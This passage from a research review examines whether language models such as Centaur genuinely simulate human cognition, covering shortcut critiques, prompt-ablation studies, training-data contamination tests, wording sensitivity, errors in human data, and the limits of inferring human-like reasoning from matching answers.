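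*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested Centaur on a task further from its training. In a game about brewing potions, 175 people chose which of six potions to attempt and then tried to find the recipe. People explored gradually and differed a good deal from one another. None of the five models tested, including Centaur, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, fully matched them, and repeated runs of the same model varied little. Centaur often needed several attempts at the same prompt to produce a valid choice.

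### Theories from simulated participants

A model with these faults may still help researchers find theories about people. In one example from Binz and colleagues, participants chose between two products based on the ratings of four experts. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Binz and colleagues turned this into a formal model, then examined the choices that Centaur predicted much better than the formal model did. In these choices, people had picked a product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it.

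They therefore replaced the strict two-step rule with a weighted average of the two considerations. This lowered the model's score on the Akaike information criterion, which combines fit with a penalty for extra parameters, from 181.7 to 71.7 (lower is better). Centaur scored 72.5, so the simple, readable model did as well. This comparison used only Centaur's predictions and did not require Centaur to behave like a person on its own.

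*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, September 2026) went further and replaced the human participants with Centaur during the search for a theory. Its system of AI agents starts with two theories. One agent designs experiments for which the theories predict different results, Centaur supplies the answers, another agent decides which theory fits better, and the system rewrites the weaker one. The team ran 25 cycles with 50 experiments, each with 25 simulated participants who made about 96 choices.

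The task was again to choose between two products, described by up to five features of differing reliability. The system started from two well-known theories. In "Take-The-Best", people decide by the most reliable feature on which the products differ. In "Tallying", they count the features on which each product is better. In the most successful new theory, people check the features in order of reliability and may stop when they find a large difference, but if no single feature decides the choice, they weigh all of them.

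Jagadish and colleagues then tested the theories on ten experiments with people. The two theories found with Centaur had mean squared errors of 0.021 and 0.034, compared with 0.110 for Take-The-Best and 0.161 for Tallying. These correspond to typical errors of about 14, 18, 33 and 40 percentage points in the share of people choosing a product. Two theories the same system had found using human participants had a slightly lower error, 0.018, but they were based on these same ten experiments.

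Centaur can succeed at this despite its failures because choosing between theories requires less accuracy than estimating behaviour. Suppose 75% of people choose product B, and two theories predict 80% and 40%. If Centaur chooses B 65% of the time, it is off by ten points but still closer to the better theory's prediction. This no longer works when the theories make similar predictions, so Jagadish and colleagues recommend switching to human participants then.

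The task also avoided Centaur's known weaknesses. It closely resembled an experiment in Psych-101, gave no feedback, and consisted of independent trials, so an early mistake could not affect later payouts. It is unclear how much of the success was due to Centaur, because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the theories and may have drawn on what it had learned about decision research. Running the same search with plain Llama or random answers in place of Centaur would help separate the two contributions. The starting theories were easy to beat, since neither includes the size of a difference.

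### The charge that Centaur uses shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a pattern that lets a model predict people's answers without the information they used to reach them. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from regularities in the order of people's choices. In some tasks, Centaur beat the specialised models even when the prompt contained no task description. In others, it did worse than those models when the earlier choices were missing.

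Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the prompts of four tasks in three ways. One version removed the instructions but kept the description of each trial. Another contained only the sequence of choices. The third replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J, regardless of the rest of the text. A model that followed this order would predict people's choices very badly.

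Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks with the first and third versions, and on two tasks with only the sequence of choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. However, it did significantly better with the original prompts than with any of the altered ones, so it was not ignoring the missing text.

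Beating the specialised models was not hard in these tasks. Liu and Ding chose the four tasks on which Centaur had the largest lead, and some of the specialised models did very badly on them. The table gives the published NLLs for the original prompts, as compiled by Oh and Gobet.

| Task | Random guessing | Specialised model | Llama 3.1 70B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening task | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
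| Multi-task reinforcement learning | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Multiple-cue judgement | 2.20 | 1.92 | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| Bandit task with related options | 3.40 | 2.76 | 2.45 | 1.83 |

In the gardening task, where people decide whether to plant a tree, a coin flip would also beat the specialised model. Beating that model is therefore weak evidence of how much information the sequence of choices contains.

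The instruction to answer J is also a doubtful test of understanding. Centaur was trained to predict what a participant did, not to follow instructions, and the transcript still shows a participant who often pressed other keys. Someone who understood the instruction and had to predict this participant's next response would conclude that the participant was not following it.

Earlier choices can also carry information about the task. If someone has chosen machine B eight times in a row, B has probably been paying well. A model can predict a ninth B from these choices without seeing any payouts. This shows that the choices and the payouts carry overlapping information, but not which one the model uses when it has both.

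### Removing parts of the prompt

In August 2026, Oh and Gobet tested the charge on many more tasks. They did not use Centaur itself for this, but eight smaller models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, that they had trained on Psych-101 in the same way. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained after they removed part of the prompt. This *information retention* is

R = (ln k − NLL with the altered prompt) / (ln k − NLL with the original prompt)

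where k is the number of possible responses and ln k is the NLL of random guessing. For two options, ln k is 0.69. If the NLL rises from 0.44 to 0.50, R is about 0.76, so the model keeps roughly three quarters of its advantage. R is 0 if the model does no better than guessing and negative if it does worse.

The table shows the average over the eight models and 27 tasks.

| Prompt | What the prompt still contains | R |
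|---|---|---|
| Original | Everything | 1.00 |
| No instructions | Every trial in full | 0.84 |
| Masked content | Choices and sentence structure, with placeholders such as "a shape" or "some points" | −0.12 |
| History only | Choices | −0.26 |

The last two prompts also include a minimal statement of the available responses. Masking what people saw and the feedback they received accounts for about 76% of the total loss, compared with 12.5% for removing the instructions. Oh and Gobet conclude that the models depend on the content of the trials, and that neither earlier choices nor sentence structure is enough.

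This is consistent with Liu and Ding's claim that instructions matter little, but it suggests a less damaging reason, namely that the trials themselves often make the task clear. For example, the instructions add little when a line shows that a participant rejected a tree and would have earned 50 points by accepting it.

The average also hides differences between tasks. Oh and Gobet confirmed that earlier choices were enough in the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu had examined. The criticism therefore holds for some tasks but not for the typical task in this set.

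### Whether a score below chance shows use of content

A negative R is hard to explain by missing information alone. A model with no information about the next response could give every option the same probability, and its R would be 0. To do worse, it has to assign high probability to wrong answers or some probability to responses that are not available.

An unfamiliar prompt could cause either problem. The models trained on transcripts with specific shapes and payouts, and had never received pages of "a shape" and "some points". That unfamiliarity, as well as the loss of content, may have made their predictions unreliable. The value of −0.26 therefore does not measure how much information the earlier choices contain, and they must contain some if people tend to repeat themselves.

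The formula can also exaggerate a loss. In a weather prediction task with two options, a typical model's NLL with the original prompt is about 0.55, which is 0.14 better than guessing. If the NLL rises by 0.25, R falls to −0.75. In a bandit task with four options, the NLL is about 0.71 and guessing gives 1.39, so the same rise leaves R at 0.63. A few tasks with a small original advantage over guessing can pull the average R below zero.

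Researchers could separate these causes by training a new model on the masked prompts. If it predicted people's behavior well, the masked prompts would contain enough information, and the original models would have failed only because the format was new to them. Researchers could also keep the prompts natural but replace the stimuli and feedback with those from other trials. If the predictions then became much worse, unfamiliar wording could not be the reason.

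One of the tasks already provides better evidence that the content matters. In the odd-one-out task, people see the names of three objects, such as a tablet, a fox and a vent, and choose the one that fits least. The objects on each trial are independent of those on earlier trials, so a participant's earlier key presses barely help predict the next one. Yet Centaur's NLL is 0.81, compared with 1.10 for guessing and 1.14 for Llama. Centaur can hardly achieve this without using the objects' names.

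Oh and Gobet used the same task to test whether the models treat independent trials as independent. They put the earlier trials into 50 random orders, and the predictions hardly changed. Shuffling did change the predictions in a task about earlier and later payments, in which each offer depends on the previous answer. This second result is less informative because shuffling creates sequences that the payment experiment could never produce, so the predictions might change just because the text is unusual.

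### Small models and familiar tasks

As described earlier, model size matters little on familiar tasks once a model has trained on Psych-101. Oh and Gobet compared 14 trained models with Centaur, which they reran on their own equipment, to find out how small a model could be and still match it. Models with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters were large enough to match Centaur on new participants in the same tasks.

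The model size needed to match Centaur depended on the rank of the model's adapters. It was about 8 billion parameters with rank 4, 3 billion with rank 8, 1.7 billion with rank 16 and 0.6 billion with rank 32. Centaur used rank 8, so the smallest models had the advantage of larger adapters relative to their size. Centaur's scores in the rerun were slightly worse than the published ones, by 0.024 on average, probably because of software differences, so matching the published scores would be somewhat harder.

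High accuracy on Psych-101 is poor evidence of broad knowledge about people, since even small models can achieve it. All 14 trained models beat the best untrained one on the familiar tasks, but only three did so on 18 new tasks from Psych-201. The small models' success does not prove that they use shortcuts, however, because they lost their advantage when the content was masked.

Oh and Gobet therefore propose using such models to estimate how predictable people are in a task, so that psychologists can see how much a theory leaves unexplained. They do not regard the models as theories of the mind, and *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes Centaur as a model of behaviour without cognition. These estimates are reliable only for tasks like those in the training data. The number game is not among the tasks that Oh and Gobet list for Psych-101, so a researcher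 would have to test such a model on human answers to the game before relying on its estimates.

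## When a match or mismatch is an artefact

Centaur's critics argued that a model can score well for the wrong reasons. That concern applies to any comparison between models and people. A poor score can also mislead, for instance when the question format impairs the model's performance or the human data are unreliable. Researchers can test for most of these errors and can often predict whether an error will raise or lower the match.

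### Exposure to the study or its data

*Contamination* means that a model's training text included the experiment, its results or its data. It usually makes the model match human data more closely, because the model can repeat what people did. It can also reduce the match. Text about a famous puzzle tends to include the solution, and a model that repeats it will differ from the many participants who got the puzzle wrong. Hullman and colleagues note that few researchers who use models in place of participants check for contamination.

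The number-game file has been public since 2016, but a model trained on it may not have memorised it. o1-mini's poor match suggests that it either had not memorised people's answers or did not use them. Contamination is a bigger concern for Tenenbaum's own examples, such as {16, 8, 2, 64}, because tutorials and papers have repeated them along with people's conclusions.

Wu and colleagues looked for contamination in CogGym by checking whether models could identify the studies. They gave each model the anonymised instructions, questions and up to 40 trials of an experiment, without any human answers, and asked for the paper's title, authors and year. The test covered 175 experiments from 59 papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 experiments (17%), Gemini 3 Flash for 18 and Claude Opus 4.7 for five. Wu and colleagues also measured how closely each model's title resembled the correct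 one, letter by letter, and correlated that similarity with how well the model matched people. None of the correlations was significant, including the one for Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.108, p = 0.184).

This is only weak reassurance. The p-value implies about 150 data points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.05 to 0.26, so a modest link is still possible. Most of the titles were wrong, and a wrong title's resemblance to the right one is largely accidental, which pulls the correlation towards zero. The test also checked only whether the model could name the paper, not whether it could recall the human answers. A model may have trained on a data file with a name unrelated to the paper's title, or it may reproduce a well-known title without having trained on the data.

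*Elephants Never Forget* (2024) describes more direct tests for data in tables. In the row completion test, the researcher gives the model several consecutive rows of a file and asks for the next one, word for word. In the feature completion test, the researcher gives the model a row with one value left out, which it could hardly guess, and asks for that value. A companion paper with the same main title reports that GPT-4 completed 125 of 136 rows of the Iris dataset, a classic table of flower measurements, while GPT-3.5 completed 35.

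For the number game, reaction times would be the best values to ask the model for. A model can guess a yes-or-no answer correctly half the time, but it is unlikely to guess an exact reaction time. If it gave many of them correctly, it would almost certainly have memorised the file. Failure would be weaker evidence that it had not, because prompting may not bring out everything a model has memorised.

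Another option is to ask the model for the published result. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) gave a model the reference to a paper and one of its claims, without the data, and flagged the study if the model's estimate of the effect was within 0.05 of the published Cohen's d. This method also flags good guesses. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) had models forecast the results of economic studies from their registered plans. All the results appeared after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, so a limit of 0.05 would have flagged nearly half of its forecasts, although it could not have read the results.

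Models can pass some apparent tests of memory without having memorised the material. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four psychological questionnaires. The models were nearly perfect at naming the trait that each item measures, but this can often be inferred from the wording. For example, an item about being reserved clearly concerns extraversion. Restoring a missing keyword is better evidence of memory. The models did this correctly for 39% of items on average, and within the GPT-5 family the rate rose from 34% for the smallest model to 79% for the largest. The Qwen3 family showed no such rise. Where larger models remember more, memory could explain part of their better match with people.

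The cleanest solution is to use human data that appeared after the model's training cutoff. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical studies, used only papers from after June 2026, the latest cutoff among its models. It also dropped 95 candidate papers that had earlier preprints. A model that is merely told to ignore what it learned after a certain date may still use that knowledge.

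New human data from an old experiment can't rule out that a model matches people because it memorized earlier results. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) tested a GPT-4 model with a training cutoff of April 2023 on a wave of a US household survey released in October 2024, but the model may have trained on text about earlier waves. New answers to the original 255 number-game sets would have the same problem because they would probably resemble the old answers, so a researcher would also need new sets. If a model matched people much better on the old sets than on similar new ones, memorization would be the likely reason.

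Good predictions are possible without contamination. In Vivalt's study, GPT-6 Astra had a mean squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect. However, the model was forecasting average effects, which is a different task from answering each item as people do.

### Small changes in wording

Rewording a question tests whether a match depends on familiar text. If it does not, the model's answers should stay roughly the same when the new wording keeps the meaning, and change as people's do when the wording changes the meaning.

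In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (August 2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues tested how people's and language models' moral ratings change when small edits alter a scenario's meaning. They took 30 scenarios from a set of 464 on which GPT-3.5's ratings had correlated at 0.95 with people's, and changed a few words or even a single letter in each. In one scenario, someone cuts off an elder's beard to shame him; in the reworded version, the purpose is to shave him. In the United States, 374 people rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions ten times each.

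| | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People's average rating of the beard scenario rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o mini's hardly changed, from −3.90 to −3.82. Over all 30 scenarios, GPT-4o mini's ratings of the reworded versions correlated at 0.98 with people's ratings of the originals, so in effect it was still rating the originals.

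Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise from similar text rather than similar meaning. This conclusion fits the two GPT models better than it fits Llama and Centaur, whose ratings changed about half as much as people's. Centaur did no better than Llama, so its training on human choices did not help here.

The original scenarios were also an easy test, because people rated every one as clearly bad (about −2 to −3.5) or clearly good (2.4 to 3.4). Judging by the published averages, a rule that gives −1 to every bad action and 1 to every good one would also correlate at 0.99 with people's ratings. A high correlation on these items therefore shows little more than that a model can tell good from bad in familiar cases. People's ratings of the reworded items fell across the middle of the scale, which makes those items a harder test whether or not a model was trained on similar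 text.

Some of the new scenarios were strange, such as closing an elevator door before an elderly mosquito can get in. The instructions told both people and models that odd wording was not an error, but the models also received example scenarios with ratings, which may have influenced their answers. People also seem to have misread some items, since they gave an average rating of 1.76 to helping a man in a wheelchair "into" a busy intersection. All four models are from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

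Models can also change their answers when a prompt's format changes but its meaning doesn't. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes a study in which replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences. In a test with a single prompt, such an effect can raise or lower the measured match with human data. If a researcher tries dozens of formats and reports only the best, the published match will be too high. Reporting the range of scores over several equivalent prompts avoids this.

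The number game allows both kinds of test. Changing 64 to 66 in {16, 8, 2, 64} rules out "powers of two" but not "even numbers", so people should become much more willing to accept 10. A model that relied on its memory of the well-known set might still reject 10. Swapping the order of "Yes" and "No" in the instructions should make no difference.

### Too much ability, or trouble with the format

A model may also differ from people because it is better at the task. GPT-4 avoided nearly all the tempting errors in the reflection problems that Hagendorff and colleagues used, so it matched people poorly.

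Wu and colleagues argue that this does not explain the low scores in CogGym. Only 11 of the 258 experiments had reported accuracy. On these, average accuracy was 0.79 for people and 0.73 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a difference that was not significant. The more accurate Gemini was relative to people, the better it matched them (r = 0.72, 95% interval 0.19 to 0.93).

Eleven experiments are very few, and the CogGym team had looked for tasks that people do well. When people are nearly always right, a model has to be right to match them, so more accurate models also match people more closely. We can learn little from the check about tasks in which people make systematic mistakes or are limited by their memory.

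Reading is one such task. People read predictable words faster, so psychologists use a language model's probability for each word to predict reading times. In earlier studies, models that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting reading times. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) shows that this relationship has reversed in studies since about 2022. For example, a large model can predict that "Tupelo" will follow "Elvis Presley was born in the city of". Many readers don't know where he was born, so the model underestimates how much that word will slow them down.

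Oh and Linzen trace the mismatch between models' predictions and human reading times to two kinds of memory: memory of past language experience and memory of earlier words in the text being read. Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion words, whereas a typical English-speaking child has experienced at most 100 million by the age of 12. Models can also access every earlier word in a text, while people forget some of them. In the sentence "The old man the boat", readers stumble because "man" turns out to be a verb, but models predict only mild difficulty. Some studies found a better fit to reading times when they limited a model's access to earlier words or trained it on less text. Oh and Linzen call the existing evidence preliminary and propose new experiments, such as measuring how long people take to read a sentence that mentions a fact and then asking whether they knew that fact.

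These findings are compatible with CogGym's. As a model becomes more capable, it probably matches people better until it reaches their level, and less well after that. The number game has no correct answers, but skill at arithmetic could still matter. Most people who saw {66, 78} did not settle on "multiples of 6", and a model that identifies the rule at once may match them less well. If arithmetic skill is the cause, the mismatch should mostly disappear for sets with an obvious pattern, such as numbers ending in 3.

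The format of a test can hide an ability that a model has. Developmental psychologists use the term *task demands* for difficulties unrelated to the skill being tested, such as understanding what the experimenter is asking. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied the idea to 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, testing four abilities in an easier and a harder format each. For analogies, they compared the model's probabilities for a fixed set of answers in the easier format and had the model write the answer itself in the harder one.

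The harder formats generally led to lower scores, especially for smaller models. This interaction with size was significant for three of the four abilities, but not for reflection problems. Those problems also showed that an easy format can overstate a model's ability. The small models slightly preferred the correct answer when the only alternative was the tempting wrong one, but they much preferred other answers to either.

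Task demands can therefore exaggerate the benefit of model size. CogGym requires answers in JSON, a structured data format, and the smallest Qwen3.5 model had an average R² of 0.08 on text, barely above the 0.07 for random answers. Trouble with the format may explain part of this low score. A researcher could check by including control questions that require no inference, such as stating that a program accepts all even numbers and then asking whether it accepts 10. A model that gets these wrong has a problem with the instructions or the format, and its other answers are weak evidence of how it generalises.

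### Errors in the human data

Random error from a small sample lowers the match, and the noise ceiling shows roughly by how much. The ceiling is estimated by comparing one half of the participants with the other, so it cannot reveal errors that affect both halves equally, such as a mistake in the experiment's software. Finding such errors requires running the experiment again.

Wu and colleagues recruited new participants for 15 randomly chosen CogGym experiments, with 30 to 67 people in each and 521 in total (anyone who took part in two experiments counts twice). They compared the new participants' average answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's, with the original human averages.

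| Average R² with the original participants | New participants | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Text (5 experiments) | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Images (5 experiments) | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Video (5 experiments) | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| All 15 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The human results replicated well, with an R² of at least 0.73 in every experiment, so poor data or faulty conversion cannot explain most of Gemini's mismatch. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the new participants, because averages over about 30 people contain more random error than averages over repeated runs of a model that mostly gives the same answer. Gemini was closer to the original averages than the new participants were in three of the 15 experiments. The average difference of 0.22 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.36, so its size is uncertain.

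The new participants' 0.84 is lower than CogGym's human reference of 0.92 to 0.95, which comes from splitting one group of participants in half. A new group answers at another time and sometimes through different software, so 0.84 is a more realistic standard for a model. It may still be too high for psychology experiments in general, because CogGym excludes experiments that prove unreliable.

A model's score can be misleading when the human experiment doesn't replicate. If the original participants showed an effect only by chance, a model that correctly shows no effect will match them poorly, while one that has learned the published claim from its training text will match them well. Repeating the experiment with new people reveals that both scores are misleading.

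Narrow samples make a match look more general than it is. All the participants in the moral rating study and the 2016 number-game dataset lived in the United States. Lin notes that training text overrepresents majority views and dominant cultural norms. If the participants share those norms, a model may match them well but match people elsewhere poorly. A researcher can test whether the match generalizes only by giving the same items to people from other populations.

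Participants who secretly use chatbots also make models look closer to people than they are. If a share q of the human answers comes from a chatbot that answers like the model under test, the gap between the model and the human average shrinks to 1 − q times its true size. In the number-game item where 18% of people and every run of three models accepted 41, replacing a tenth of the human answers with such a chatbot's would raise the human figure to about 26% and reduce the gap from 82 to 74 percentage points. Asking participants about chatbot use, as Hagendorff and colleagues did, catches only those who admit it. Supervised sessions are safer, and so are data collected before chatbots became common, such as the 2016 number-game answers.

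## Does matching human answers show human-like reasoning?

Suppose a language model's answers closely match people's, and none of the artefacts in the previous section explains the match. To conclude that the model reasons as people do, a researcher needs an argument like this:

1. The model's answers match people's.
2. The match is not an artefact.
3. A model that used a different process would have answered differently.
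4. Therefore, the model's process resembles the human one.

Comparisons with human data can show that a model's answers match people's, and further checks can rule out artefacts. It is much harder to establish whether a different process would have produced different answers, because that concerns systems nobody has tested. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* uses the term "ascription fallacy" for explaining an AI system's answers with a theory of the human mind only because they match human answers.

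Taken literally, the premise is almost always false, since some other process could have given the same answers. A graded version is more useful. A match supports a similar process to the extent that this ratio is greater than 1:

P(match | similar process) / P(match | different process)

The strength of the evidence from a match is a ratio: the probability of the match if the model uses a process similar to people's, divided by its probability if the model uses a different process. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds of a similar process by ten, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. The ratio depends on which different process the researcher has in mind, so a match that is strong evidence against one alternative may not be evidence against another.

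### Two processes with the same response proportions

In the number game, the ratio can be exactly 1. In the earlier example, a person sees {16} and considers three rules. The posterior is then 0.76 for "powers of two", 0.09 for "even numbers" and 0.15 for "2 to 32".

One way to answer is by *weighing*, where the person adds up the posterior probabilities of all the rules that include a given target, then says yes with that total probability. Another is by *picking*, where the person adopts a single rule at the start, with a probability equal to its posterior, and applies it to every target without doubt.

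| Target | Rules that include it | Share of yes answers, weighing | Share of yes answers, picking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | All three | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 64 | Powers of two, even numbers | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 10 | Even numbers, 2 to 32 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 17 | 2 to 32 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 50 | Even numbers | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 87 | None | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The columns agree for any list of rules and any examples. Someone who picks one rule, choosing each with probability equal to its posterior, says yes to a target whenever that rule includes it. Their probability of saying yes is therefore the sum of the posteriors of all the rules that include the target. Someone who weighs all the rules by their posteriors says yes with the same probability.

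A score that uses only response proportions therefore can't distinguish weighing from picking, however many people take part. A person who picks has a definite belief about the rule, could state it, and may be confidently wrong, while a person who weighs remains uncertain throughout. Even if a language model reproduced the proportions perfectly, we would not know whether it resembled the first person, the second, or neither.

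### What one person's answers add

The two processes predict different patterns in one person's answers. The numbers 10 and 20 fit the same two of the three rules, so a person who picks one rule will accept both numbers or reject both. A person who weighs the rules decides separately for each number, and will accept one and reject the other with probability 2 × 0.24 × 0.76, or about 0.36.

In the 2016 dataset, each worker judged 30 targets per set. Suppose the 30 targets after {16} are spread roughly evenly, with two powers of two up to 32, three other even numbers up to 32, five odd numbers between 3 and 31, ten even numbers above 32 (but not 64), and ten numbers that fit none of the rules. Someone who picks one rule will say yes 2 times if the rule is "powers of two", 15 times if it is "even numbers" and 10 times if it is "2 to 32". Someone who weighs several rules will usually say yes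 between 3 and 6 times, to scattered numbers.

Both processes average 4.4 yes answers per person, but the standard deviation between people is 1.4 for weighing and 4.4 for picking. A person who weighs has only about an 8% chance of giving answers that fit one of the three rules perfectly. In nearly all of those cases, the rule is "powers of two", because the person happens to reject everything else. Even that pattern is ten times as likely under picking, at 76%.

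Lapses make real answers harder to classify. With the lapse rate of 0.15 used earlier, a person who picks would give a flawless set of 30 answers only about 10% of the time. Researchers would therefore have to compare how probable each person's answers are under the two processes. Even with lapses, the chance of different answers to 10 and 20 would be much higher for weighing (about 40%) than for picking (about 14%). A harder problem is that people consider many more than three rules. For example, 20 is a multiple of five and 12 is not, so different answers to these two numbers need not mean that someone is weighing.

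Another process could also produce the response proportions in the table. Each person might calculate the same probabilities as someone who weighs, but say yes whenever the probability is above a personal threshold, with thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1 across people. These people would answer 10 and 20 consistently, as people who pick do. But someone who picked "even numbers" would accept 50 and reject 17, and none of these people would, because 50 has the lower probability.

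If a researcher asks a language model about each target in a separate query, a model that picks one rule may pick a different one each time. Its answers about 10 and 20 will then disagree as often as if it were weighing the rules. If the researcher instead asks all 30 questions in one conversation, the model can see its earlier answers. Lin notes that a superficial feature of the prompt may determine the first reply, and that later replies may agree with it only because the model continues the text coherently.

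A possible solution is to have the model reason about the examples before it sees any target. The researcher then makes 30 copies of that reasoning text and adds a different target to each. The answers then share one line of reasoning but cannot influence one another. Repeating this with many reasoning texts would show whether the model settles on a rule.

### Similar effects with different errors

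The processes in the number game example give identical proportions, but the match is much looser in many published comparisons. Researchers often check only whether a model shows the same effect as people, such as doing worse in one condition than in another, and many different processes could produce that effect.

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for differences behind such shared effects. They gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychology tasks and compared the answers with human data from earlier studies. The models came from 23 families and had between 0.36 and 141 billion parameters.

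| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 2-back: wrongly reporting a match for an ordinary letter | 7% | 33% |
| Stroop: accuracy when word and colour agree | 98% | 93% |
| Stroop: accuracy when they conflict | 93% | 56% |
| False memory: accepting a related word that was not on the list | 77% | 45% |
| False belief: accuracy | 98% | 77% |
| General knowledge: accuracy | 72% | 66% |
| General knowledge: average confidence | 79% | 86% |

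In the 2-back task, participants see a series of letters and say whether the current one matches the letter two places earlier. Some non-matching letters are *lures*, which appeared recently but in the wrong place. Both people and models responded "match" to lures more often than to ordinary non-matching letters. This similarity alone doesn't show that the models make the same mistake as people, because the models also responded "match" to a third of the ordinary letters and hardly distinguished true matches from lures. Their rates of "match" responses to true matches and to lures differed by 5 percentage points, compared with 37 for people.

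The Stroop task tests whether people can name a colour while ignoring a word that names a different one. Models and people both did worse when the word and colour conflicted, but accuracy fell by 37 percentage points for the models and by 5 for people. On conflicting items, the models answered with the word 38% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

People's confidence also separated correct from incorrect answers much better than the models' confidence did. Hou and colleagues measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 means that confidence is uninformative. People scored 0.71 and the models 0.57. When the researchers used next-token probabilities instead of written confidence ratings, the score rose to 0.76 in the 41 models with enough data. The models' probabilities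 therefore contained information about which answers were right that their written ratings mostly did not reflect.

In another task, models classified strings of letters and then placed a low or high bet on each answer. Of the 54 models, 37 always made the same bet. Gemma 3 27B was right 87% of the time and always bet low. A follow-up with different labels for the bets suggested that many models preferred one label, so their bets were poor evidence of confidence.

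Some of the differences were smaller in larger models. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the differences in Stroop interference and confidence were no longer statistically reliable, although nine models are too few to rule them out. These models still reported more false matches than people did in the 2-back task. Across all 13 tasks, larger models' results were not consistently closer to those of people.

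These results are better evidence against a simple claim that the models resemble people than evidence of how the models work. Nobody gave the text versions to people, so part of each difference may come from adapting the tasks to text. For example, the models could see earlier letters and word lists, whereas people had to remember them. *Not Even Wrong* raises the same problem with Centaur, whose training data include text transcripts of tasks that people did with images and time limits. Hou and colleagues also collected only one answer per step from each model, at temperature 0, and did not test closed models.

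### When a good fit is weak evidence

Psychologists were debating this problem long before language models existed. In *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), Roberts and Pashler argued that a close fit between a theory and data is not persuasive on its own. Readers also need to know which outcomes the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule out those outcomes, and how likely they were beforehand.

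Roberts and Pashler's *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)* argues that a good fit is meaningful only if the theory could plausibly have failed to fit. Rodgers and Rowe had given six examples of lasting theories supported by good fits, including Kepler's. Roberts and Pashler replied that the three examples from outside psychology were good practice, because it was clear which observations would have contradicted the theory. Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, likewise holds that a theory gains strong support only by passing a test it could plausibly have failed.

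In the replication of 156 studies described earlier, language models often showed effects that people had not. If a single model had the highest reported rates for both real and absent effects (81% and 83%), it would show an effect about equally often whether or not people did. Its agreement with the real effects would then be almost no evidence that it reasons like a person. Hullman and colleagues describe other common checks, such as whether raters can tell a model's text from a person's, or whether the model's written reasons sound sensible. A process very different from human reasoning could pass these checks too, especially since models learn from large amounts of text in which people explain themselves.

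*Not Even Wrong* applies the standard to Centaur. A theory of memory should rule out some results, such as memories that become easier to recall over time, or better recall of long lists than of short ones. According to the critique, Centaur's method could reproduce these impossible results as easily as the real ones, given suitable training data. If so, we could learn little about what is distinctive in human thought from Centaur's success with human data.

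The critique also compares Centaur's 70 billion parameters with its 10 million training choices, a ratio of 7,000 to 1. This overstates the problem, because Binz and colleagues trained only the adapters, which have about 100 million parameters, or roughly ten per choice. Centaur also predicted the choices of participants who were not in its training data, so it had not merely memorised answers. But this does not answer the main objection, because a model trained on the choices of an imaginary species might predict new members of that species just as well.

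*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* tries to show that general-purpose language models can match Centaur. In the two-step task, the researchers gave five such models a file describing the rewards. The models had a negative log-likelihood (NLL, where lower means a better fit to human choices) of 0.54 to 0.58 per decision, compared with 0.51 for Centaur and 0.61 for a specialised learning model. However, the file showed which options would pay out on the current trial, which people could not know when they chose. When the researchers removed this information, two of the models had NLLs of 0.67 and 0.69, close to the 0.693 for random guessing.

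The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary models equal Centaur when given the same information. Its estimates also came from repeated sampling, while Centaur's came from next-token probabilities. But it unintentionally provides a counterexample to the premise about different processes, because a system that looked up the payouts came close to Centaur's score, and no person could have chosen that way.

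### What a score is supposed to measure

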